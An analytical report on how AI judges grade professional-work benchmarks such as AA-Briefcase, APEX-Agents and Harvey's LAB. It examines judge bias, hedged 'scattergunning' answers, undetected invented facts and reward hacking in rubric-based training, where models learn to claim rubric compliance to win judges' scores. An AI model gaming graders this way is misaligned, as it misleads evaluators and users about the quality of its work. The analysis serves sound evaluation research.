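The interval does not cover errors that all the judges share. Suppose a model's document layout leads all three judges to pick its work over equally good work by others 55% of the time. The model's rating would be 35 points too high, which is more than the published margin. A shared bias toward longer documents would have the same effect. Length may explain much of the judges' success in the experiment with lawyers' drafts.

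After a first round of varied pairings, the company mostly compares models with similar ratings, because results that are hard to predict are more informative. But judges are least reliable when two deliverables are close in quality, so the order at the top of the leaderboard depends largely on the comparisons they find hardest.

### AA-Briefcase and its three grades

The tasks in AA-Briefcase are private. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, which experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group developed over months. The deliverables include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups. For each task, an agent has to search hundreds of files, some of which contradict one another. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

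The projects run over several simulated weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its own deliverables. For later weeks, it may receive standard versions of the earlier work instead. The models are easier to compare because they all start each task from the same files, but the work is less realistic, since a wrong assumption in the first week of a real project can spoil everything that follows.

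Judges grade the work in three ways:

- **Rubric:** a judge marks each criterion pass or fail, for example whether the model found a requirement hidden in the source files.
- **Analysis:** a judge compares two models' deliverables and chooses the one with the deeper and better-structured analysis.
- **Presentation:** a judge chooses the more professionally presented of the two.

GDPval's experts gave a single verdict on content and presentation together, so it was unclear how much formatting had influenced them. AA-Briefcase can show that a model's presentation is good but its analysis is poor, if the judges can assess each without being influenced by the other.

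The pairwise comparisons use the same three judges as GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide the rubric criteria between them, and each criterion is marked by the same judge for every model so that results stay comparable. If that judge misreads the criterion, it will probably do so for most models. The mistake may not change the ranking, but there is no second judge to reveal it.

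Artificial Analysis combines the rubric, analysis and presentation results into one Elo rating, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000. It first turns the rubric results into simulated matches, in which a fixed rule compares two models' results. Its methodology gives no weights for the three parts, so readers can't work out how far good presentation could make up for failed criteria.

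The combined rating also doesn't show how much of the work was wrong. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50% on the rubric. If the simulated matches are decided only by which model did better, a model that meets 9 of 20 criteria against a rival's 8 gets the same win as one that meets all 20.

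### Narrow intervals and different rankings

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with 1811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. Their intervals are about ±10 points, less than half as wide as GDPval-AA's, although AA-Briefcase has fewer than half as many tasks.

That margin is probably too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Against an equal opponent, 10 Elo points correspond to 1.4 percentage points in the win rate. To estimate a model's average win rate that precisely from 91 tasks, its win rate would have to vary between tasks with a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. This is hard to believe for projects that range from data science to strategy in heavy industry. The same calculation for GDPval-AA gives a more plausible 27 points. AA-Briefcase's intervals therefore probably show how precisely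 the judges' verdicts on these deliverables determine the rating, but not how much the rating might change with 91 other tasks.

The two leaderboards also rank some models very differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA but 124 points behind on AA-Briefcase, so its expected score against Opus falls from 49% to 33%. This could happen if Kimi's developer had practised on GDPval's public tasks, or if Kimi is worse at searching through hundreds of files. Both leaderboards use the same pairwise judges, so a general bias against Kimi's style is an unlikely explanation. AA-Briefcase's separate rubric judges could still account for part of the difference.

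### The judge-quality term

Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase and version 2.1 of GDPval-AA both calculate ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, if p is the expected score from the Elo formula and q is the judge's quality, the probability that the judge prefers model A is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

In Crowd-BT, a judge with a quality of 1 follows the Elo formula exactly, and one with a quality of 0.5 chooses at random. If the Elo formula gives A a 75% chance of winning and the judge's quality is 0.9, the judge prefers A 70% of the time. Under the ordinary Elo formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Crowd-BT counts some of A's losses as the judge's mistakes and estimates the lead at 191 points.

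The correction matters most when a weak model beats a strong one. A model with an 800-point lead has a 1% chance of losing under the ordinary formula, but about an 11% chance with a judge quality of 0.9, so a loss lowers its rating much less with the correction. According to Artificial Analysis, the correction changed the scores but largely preserved the order of the models.

The company estimates the judges' quality from past verdicts on the same benchmark, with separate estimates for analysis and presentation in AA-Briefcase. These estimates measure how well the verdicts fit a single ranking of the models, and verdicts can fit one well without being correct. For example, if the same models always wrote the longest documents and the judges always preferred the longer one, the verdicts would fit a single ranking and the estimated quality would be high, even if the judges had ignored the content.

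The correction doesn't cover the simulated rubric matches, because a fixed rule decides them instead of a judge. However, the rule compares marks given by language models, and any mistakes in those marks enter the combined rating uncorrected.

### Citations the judge cannot check

The judges that mark AA-Briefcase's rubrics receive the task instructions, one criterion and the deliverable, but not the source files. They are instructed to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail a criterion merely because they cannot open a cited source.

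Suppose a board paper claims that customer complaints rose by 40% and cites an email by sender and date, but the email gives a rise of 14%. If the criterion asks whether the paper supports its claims about complaints with a source, the judge passes the paper because the citation is precise. It would also pass the paper if the cited email did not exist.

The judge can catch the error if the criterion gives the correct figure, 14%. Good criteria can make up for some of the missing files, but only for facts that the rubric's writers expected to matter. A long report may contain dozens of other claims that no criterion covers.

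Giving the judge hundreds of files for every criterion would be expensive, which may be why the company doesn't do it. GDPval-AA's judges do receive the reference files, but they may not check each citation. On a third leaderboard, which uses tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, a separate check compares the deliverables with their source documents. AA-Briefcase's methodology doesn't specify whether the judges that compare analysis see the source files. If they don't, an invented source could make an analysis look better supported and help it win.

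### Have people checked these judges?

Artificial Analysis has compared some of its graders with people, but only on easier material. In August 2026, it chose GPT-5.6 Luna to grade three question-answering benchmarks, citing the model's strong agreement with human judgement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The grader on those benchmarks compares a model's answer with a reference answer. This result does not carry over to choosing between two board presentations, which is a different task.

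GDPval-AA's methodology and launch announcement report no comparison between human graders and the current panel of judges. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as a judge against experts on the same tasks, but in that test GPT-5 compared models' work with a professional's. GDPval-AA now uses other judges, mostly to compare one model's work with another's.

AA-Briefcase reports no comparison with human graders either, for the judges that mark the rubrics or for those that compare analysis and presentation. Such a test would also be expensive, because to check a deliverable properly, an expert would have to search the same emails and spreadsheets as the agent.

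A useful test of either panel would focus on models with similar ratings, since judges and experts can easily agree that a current model does better work than GPT-4o. It would also need to report agreement separately for each developer's models, to show whether the judges' errors favour some developers. The company would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the judges, and the first panel on GDPval-AA lasted only about three months.

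## Deliverables that satisfy a judge without being sound

In 2026, the companies behind two professional benchmarks found that their grading could reward work a client would reject. The main fault was in what the rubrics covered, so a judge could apply every criterion correctly and still pass a bad deliverable.

### Hedged answers in APEX-Agents

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers. Its 480 tasks are split evenly between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each is set in one of 33 simulated projects, which contain 166 files on average. A rubric has about four criteria, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them.

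Of the 480 tasks, 422 require a written reply instead of a file, and some replies are very short. In one task, the agent has to find a company's correct share price and earnings per share in the project's files and give the price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places.

Suppose an agent finds two possible share prices and reports a ratio for each, 18.40 and 19.75. If the criterion is that the reply gives a ratio of 18.40, the reply passes, even though the person who asked still doesn't know which ratio to use.

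Scattergunning is Mercor's term for giving several answers when the files specify a single one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they discovered it in early July. The criteria only checked whether the correct information was included, so agents lost nothing by adding wrong answers. If an agent's first guess is right 50% of the time and its second guess 30% of the time, giving both raises its chance of passing from 50% to 80%, even though the agent is no better at identifying the correct one.

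Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this while it revised the benchmark.

### Why the first test of the judge missed it

Vidgen and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, before publishing the benchmark. Experts who could not see the judge's verdicts gave 747 marks to three models' work on 60 tasks.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 208 | 4 |
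| Experts: not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 98.5% of the criteria. It wrongly failed 4 of the 212 that the experts marked as met (a false-negative rate of 1.9%) and wrongly passed 7 of the other 535 (a false-positive rate of 1.3%). It also passed every criterion when it graded the experts' solutions to all 480 tasks.

These are good results, but they measure whether the judge applied the criteria as the experts did. If an expert and the judge both look for 18.40 and both find it in a list of ratios, the verdict counts as correct in the table. The experts' solutions could not reveal the problem either if each solution gave only one answer.

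### Mercor's repair

Version 1.1, released in September 2026, changed the tasks, the agents' instructions and the judge. Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times and kept 80 from each profession. *APEX-Agents 1.1* lists 955 criteria for the resulting 240 tasks. Where a task had more than one defensible answer, Mercor added the missing information to the project's emails, spreadsheets or other documents. Mercor also added a definition of scattergunning to the agents' instructions, with a warning that it scores zero.

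To build and test the new judge, Mercor's researchers marked 1,407 criteria from 337 agent runs by hand. They chose DeepSeek V4 Flash because it was the most accurate model before any tuning, then used the program GEPA to search for better instructions. They kept 354 of the marked criteria out of this search and tested the finished judge on them. When an answer is hedged, the judge fails only the criteria the hedging affects. The rest of the reply can still earn credit, but one failed criterion is enough to fail the task.

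Bennett and colleagues report a "massively improved detection rate for scattergunning" on the 354 criteria, but the false-negative rate rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. They don't define that rate. It is presumably the share of met criteria that the judge wrongly fails, as in the January paper, because they present the rise as a trade-off for better detection. Hedging that the judge misses would then count as a false positive. The rise would amount to only about ten more wrong verdicts even if all 354 criteria had been met, so its size is uncertain.

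The new judge was also more accurate than three independent human graders were on average. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because Mercor's own researchers wrote the correct marks and GEPA tuned the judge's instructions on other marks by the same people. The judge could therefore learn where they drew the line between a hedge and a harmless note in brackets, a distinction that Bennett and colleagues describe as often quite subtle. The comparison shows that the judge applies Mercor's definition better than a typical grader, but a client might draw the line elsewhere.

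An agent has to meet every criterion, so a judge with independent errors at the new rate would fail about 28% of flawless replies to a task with four criteria, up from about 20% at the old rate.

The leaderboard suggests the real effect is smaller. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its runs. If the judge wrongly failed a random 8% of met criteria, even a perfect agent would pass a four-criterion task on all four runs only about 26% of the time. The judge's false negatives must be rarer in ordinary work than in Mercor's sample, or concentrated in the same tasks. The sample may well contain unusually many borderline hedges, since Mercor built it to teach the judge to recognise them.

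### How the scores moved

Scores rose overall, which Bennett and colleagues attribute to the clearer tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place with 68.6%, but the order below it changed. To isolate the effect of the new judge, they compared its scores with those of a judge that did not look for scattergunning. Some older models lost more than 20%, even though their instructions had warned them about scattergunning, while newer models generally lost nothing.

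That pattern is some evidence that the judge penalises hedging specifically rather than being stricter overall. But the older models' losses probably include some correct answers that the judge wrongly treated as hedges.

The revised tasks also give more weight to whether an agent looks for the missing information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Those two models did much better on the tasks where they searched. This test is realistic, since a junior banker is also expected to look up which method the firm uses.

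However, Mercor had to remove ambiguity from the tasks before it could penalise hedging fairly. Bennett and colleagues accept that giving several answers is arguably right when the files don't settle the question. A consultant in that position might show the client two scenarios or ask which one to use. Version 1.1 doesn't test whether an agent can recognise an ambiguous question, because every task has one correct answer.

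AA-AnalystAgent, the benchmark of spreadsheet questions, instructs its judge to grade the answer that a response commits to and ignore any alternative in brackets, so hedging neither raises nor lowers the score. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of APEX-Agents that still uses 452 of the original tasks and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, so scattergunning may raise scores there.

### Invented facts in legal work

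APEX-Agents' rubrics did not penalise extra wrong answers. The rubrics in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) are far longer, but they similarly failed to penalise invented facts.

Harvey released LAB in May 2026 to test longer legal work than earlier benchmarks had covered. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) gives the example of a software company being sold for $458 million. The agent reviews eight material contracts and related documents, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo has to meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

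Artificial Analysis runs LAB on 120 private tasks, five from each of 24 areas of law. The first version had no check for invented facts. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led in July, meeting 93.6% of the criteria but passing only 14.2% of the tasks in full. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge, and the company had compared it with a panel of other leading models.

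The rubrics now contain between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55, but they can still miss an invented fact. Suppose a memo finds all nine issues but also says that a major customer has consented to the sale, when no document mentions any consent. The memo could meet all 57 criteria, and the deal team might then fail to ask for a consent it needs. The rubric's writers would have to anticipate this invention to include a criterion against it.

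In Harvey's studies, lawyers often chose between two otherwise comprehensive answers based on hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model). Harvey and Artificial Analysis therefore added a check for hallucinations in version 1.1.

### A lister and a skeptic

The check compares each deliverable with the task's source documents in two stages. A judge called the lister first looks for false statements and quotes the evidence. It looks for three kinds:

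- statements that contradict a source document
- content that the deliverable attributes to a document that doesn't contain it
- specific claims about the case with no basis in any of the documents.

A second judge, the skeptic, then checks each flagged statement against the same documents. It upholds the flag, dismisses it or merges it with another, and rates the error's severity. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a substantive point, while a minor one is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

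A single material hallucination reduces the task score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the three rubric judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) that find the deliverable meets every criterion. All three mark the whole rubric, whereas each of AA-Briefcase's judges marks only part of it and has no access to the source files.

The skeptic can remove false alarms but is not meant to find errors that the lister missed. This design makes sense when one upheld flag makes a model fail the whole task, but it probably leaves some inventions undetected. Artificial Analysis chose the method after comparing it with other checkers, including in an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It found GPT-6 Sol effective at detecting material hallucinations, but its methodology gives no figures for how often the check misses an invention or upholds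 a flag that a lawyer would dismiss.

The check doesn't cover citations to case law, statutes or legal doctrine, so it wouldn't catch a memo that relies on a nonexistent court decision, although a lawyer who filed one could be in serious trouble. Checking legal citations would require a legal database, because the source documents contain the facts of the case, not the whole of the law.

### How much the check changes

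Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows that the rubric alone was a poor measure of sound work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6 Astra met only 90.6% of the criteria but scored nearly as much, 8.6%, because it averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task. If hallucinations occurred at random across tasks, about 19% of Muse Spark's tasks would have none, compared with 97% of GPT-6 Astra's.

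The testing company Vals AI also runs LAB on 120 private tasks, but without a hallucination check. Its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages their pass rates. The table compares models that appear on both the Vals AI and Artificial Analysis leaderboards, using each model's highest effort setting on the latter.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI (no check) | Score, Artificial Analysis (with check) | Material hallucinations per task |
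|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra overtakes three models that fabricate more. The check is probably a large part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher with the check than without it. The two companies also use different judges and give the agents different tools.

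Vals AI mentions that Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Up to 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, may therefore have been impossible for any model to pass.

### OpenAI's models and an OpenAI checker

Every OpenAI model in the top fifteen averages at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while every other model in that group averages at least 0.36. Artificial Analysis says it chose GPT-6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, for the hallucination check.

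OpenAI's models may invent less. They also meet slightly fewer criteria than Meta's, as one would expect if they leave out doubtful points. But a checker may also overlook a claim it would have made itself. If GPT-6 Sol tends to read a vague clause one way, it may accept that reading from another OpenAI model and flag a different reading from a Meta model.

Artificial Analysis tested the three rubric judges for self-preference and found little. It reports no such test in its methodology for the hallucination check, which affects the ranking more because a single upheld flag can cancel the verdicts of all three judges. Lawyers could settle whether the check favours models from the checker's own company by reviewing a sample of statements from each company's models, including ones it did not flag. Running the check with another company's model would be cheaper and would at least show whether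 the gap depends on the checker.

### When models train on rubric scores

Fixing one gap in a rubric matters less if training leads models to exploit others. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A rubric score is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. An answer that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.8, even if it also includes a page of irrelevant or harmful advice that no criterion covers.

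In reward hacking, a model's score rises while the quality the score is meant to measure falls. The problem is older than rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work in which training too hard on a learned measure of human preference eventually made answers worse by a more reliable measure.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same effect on medical questions, even with a strong judge. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a model's answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper attributes such losses to qualities the rubric leaves out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

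*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on rubric scores for medical consultations, its answers scored five points higher for coverage but 28 points lower for appropriateness, less than half the level before training. The result was similar for both model sizes tested and in every repetition. Two judges from different companies, working without a rubric, also preferred the model as it was before this training, one in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all.

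Models can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and the judge could give them high scores. The researchers searched for such phrases and had the flagged answers graded again, with instructions not to reward the claims alone. At one point in training, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so their scores no longer showed which was better.

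Grading the same answers with a second judge can reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger model from a different family on questions unlike those in training. If the training judge's scores diverge from the second judge's, the model is probably learning what raises the training judge's scores. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. But a second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect a quality the rubric doesn't cover.

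All of these comparisons use language models in place of experts. LongJudgeBench showed that judges without a rubric are not very dependable on long documents, so their preference for the untrained model does not prove that doctors would share it. Still, the same models favoured the trained model when they had the rubric, and this reversal is good evidence that the rubric score had stopped tracking overall quality.

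### Harvey trains on its own kind of task

This matters for LAB because Harvey has trained a model, Tenet, on very similar tasks. Tenet is based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and was trained on about 1,750 simulated legal cases. An older Kimi model judged its work against expert rubrics. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion. A small term also favoured concise work, which should discourage padding.

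Harvey reports that Tenet passes almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. Tenet can't simply have memorised the answers to held-out tasks, but it may have learned what Harvey's rubrics tend to reward. Harvey doesn't report whether lawyers preferred Tenet's work or whether its hallucination rate rose or fell, so the gain could reflect better legal work, a better fit to the rubrics, or both.

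Harvey also found that Tenet did much better than Kimi K3 on the law tasks in APEX-Agents, which Tenet had not been trained on. This suggests a more general improvement, but part of the difference may come from the software used to run the models. Harvey ran Tenet in its own set-up but compared it mainly with the scores Mercor had published. Without any extra training, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's set-up and 67.5% in Harvey's. Harvey also used the original judge, which did not penalise scattergunning.

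### Who gains from these benchmarks

Both companies have a commercial interest in their benchmarks. Harvey sells legal AI, and Tenet's second place on the company's benchmark helps to advertise it. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey is valued at $15.5 billion and its investors include OpenAI. OpenAI's models hold the top three places on Artificial Analysis' version of LAB, though nothing Harvey published suggests that the investment influenced the tasks or the check.

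Mercor benefits when AI developers want more work from experts, and a benchmark that models often fail can help create that demand. Harvey also used Mercor's benchmark to demonstrate the success of Tenet, a model that Mercor had helped build by supplying Harvey with expert training data.

The repairs are real despite these interests. Mercor published a fault in its own benchmark and withheld scores because of it, and Harvey helped add a check that lowers most models' scores. But both companies chose which faults to look for, and their tests show only that the new grading handles those faults better. The January test of APEX-Agents found 98.5% agreement with experts about six months before Mercor discovered scattergunning. A high figure for the new judge would likewise not rule out a fault that nobody has looked for yet.

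Outsiders can look for such faults in APEX-Agents 1.1 because Mercor has released its tasks, rubrics and evaluation software. Harvey has published more than 1,000 of LAB's tasks, but the 120 that produce the leaderboard scores are private. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on them and for outsiders to find what their rubrics miss.
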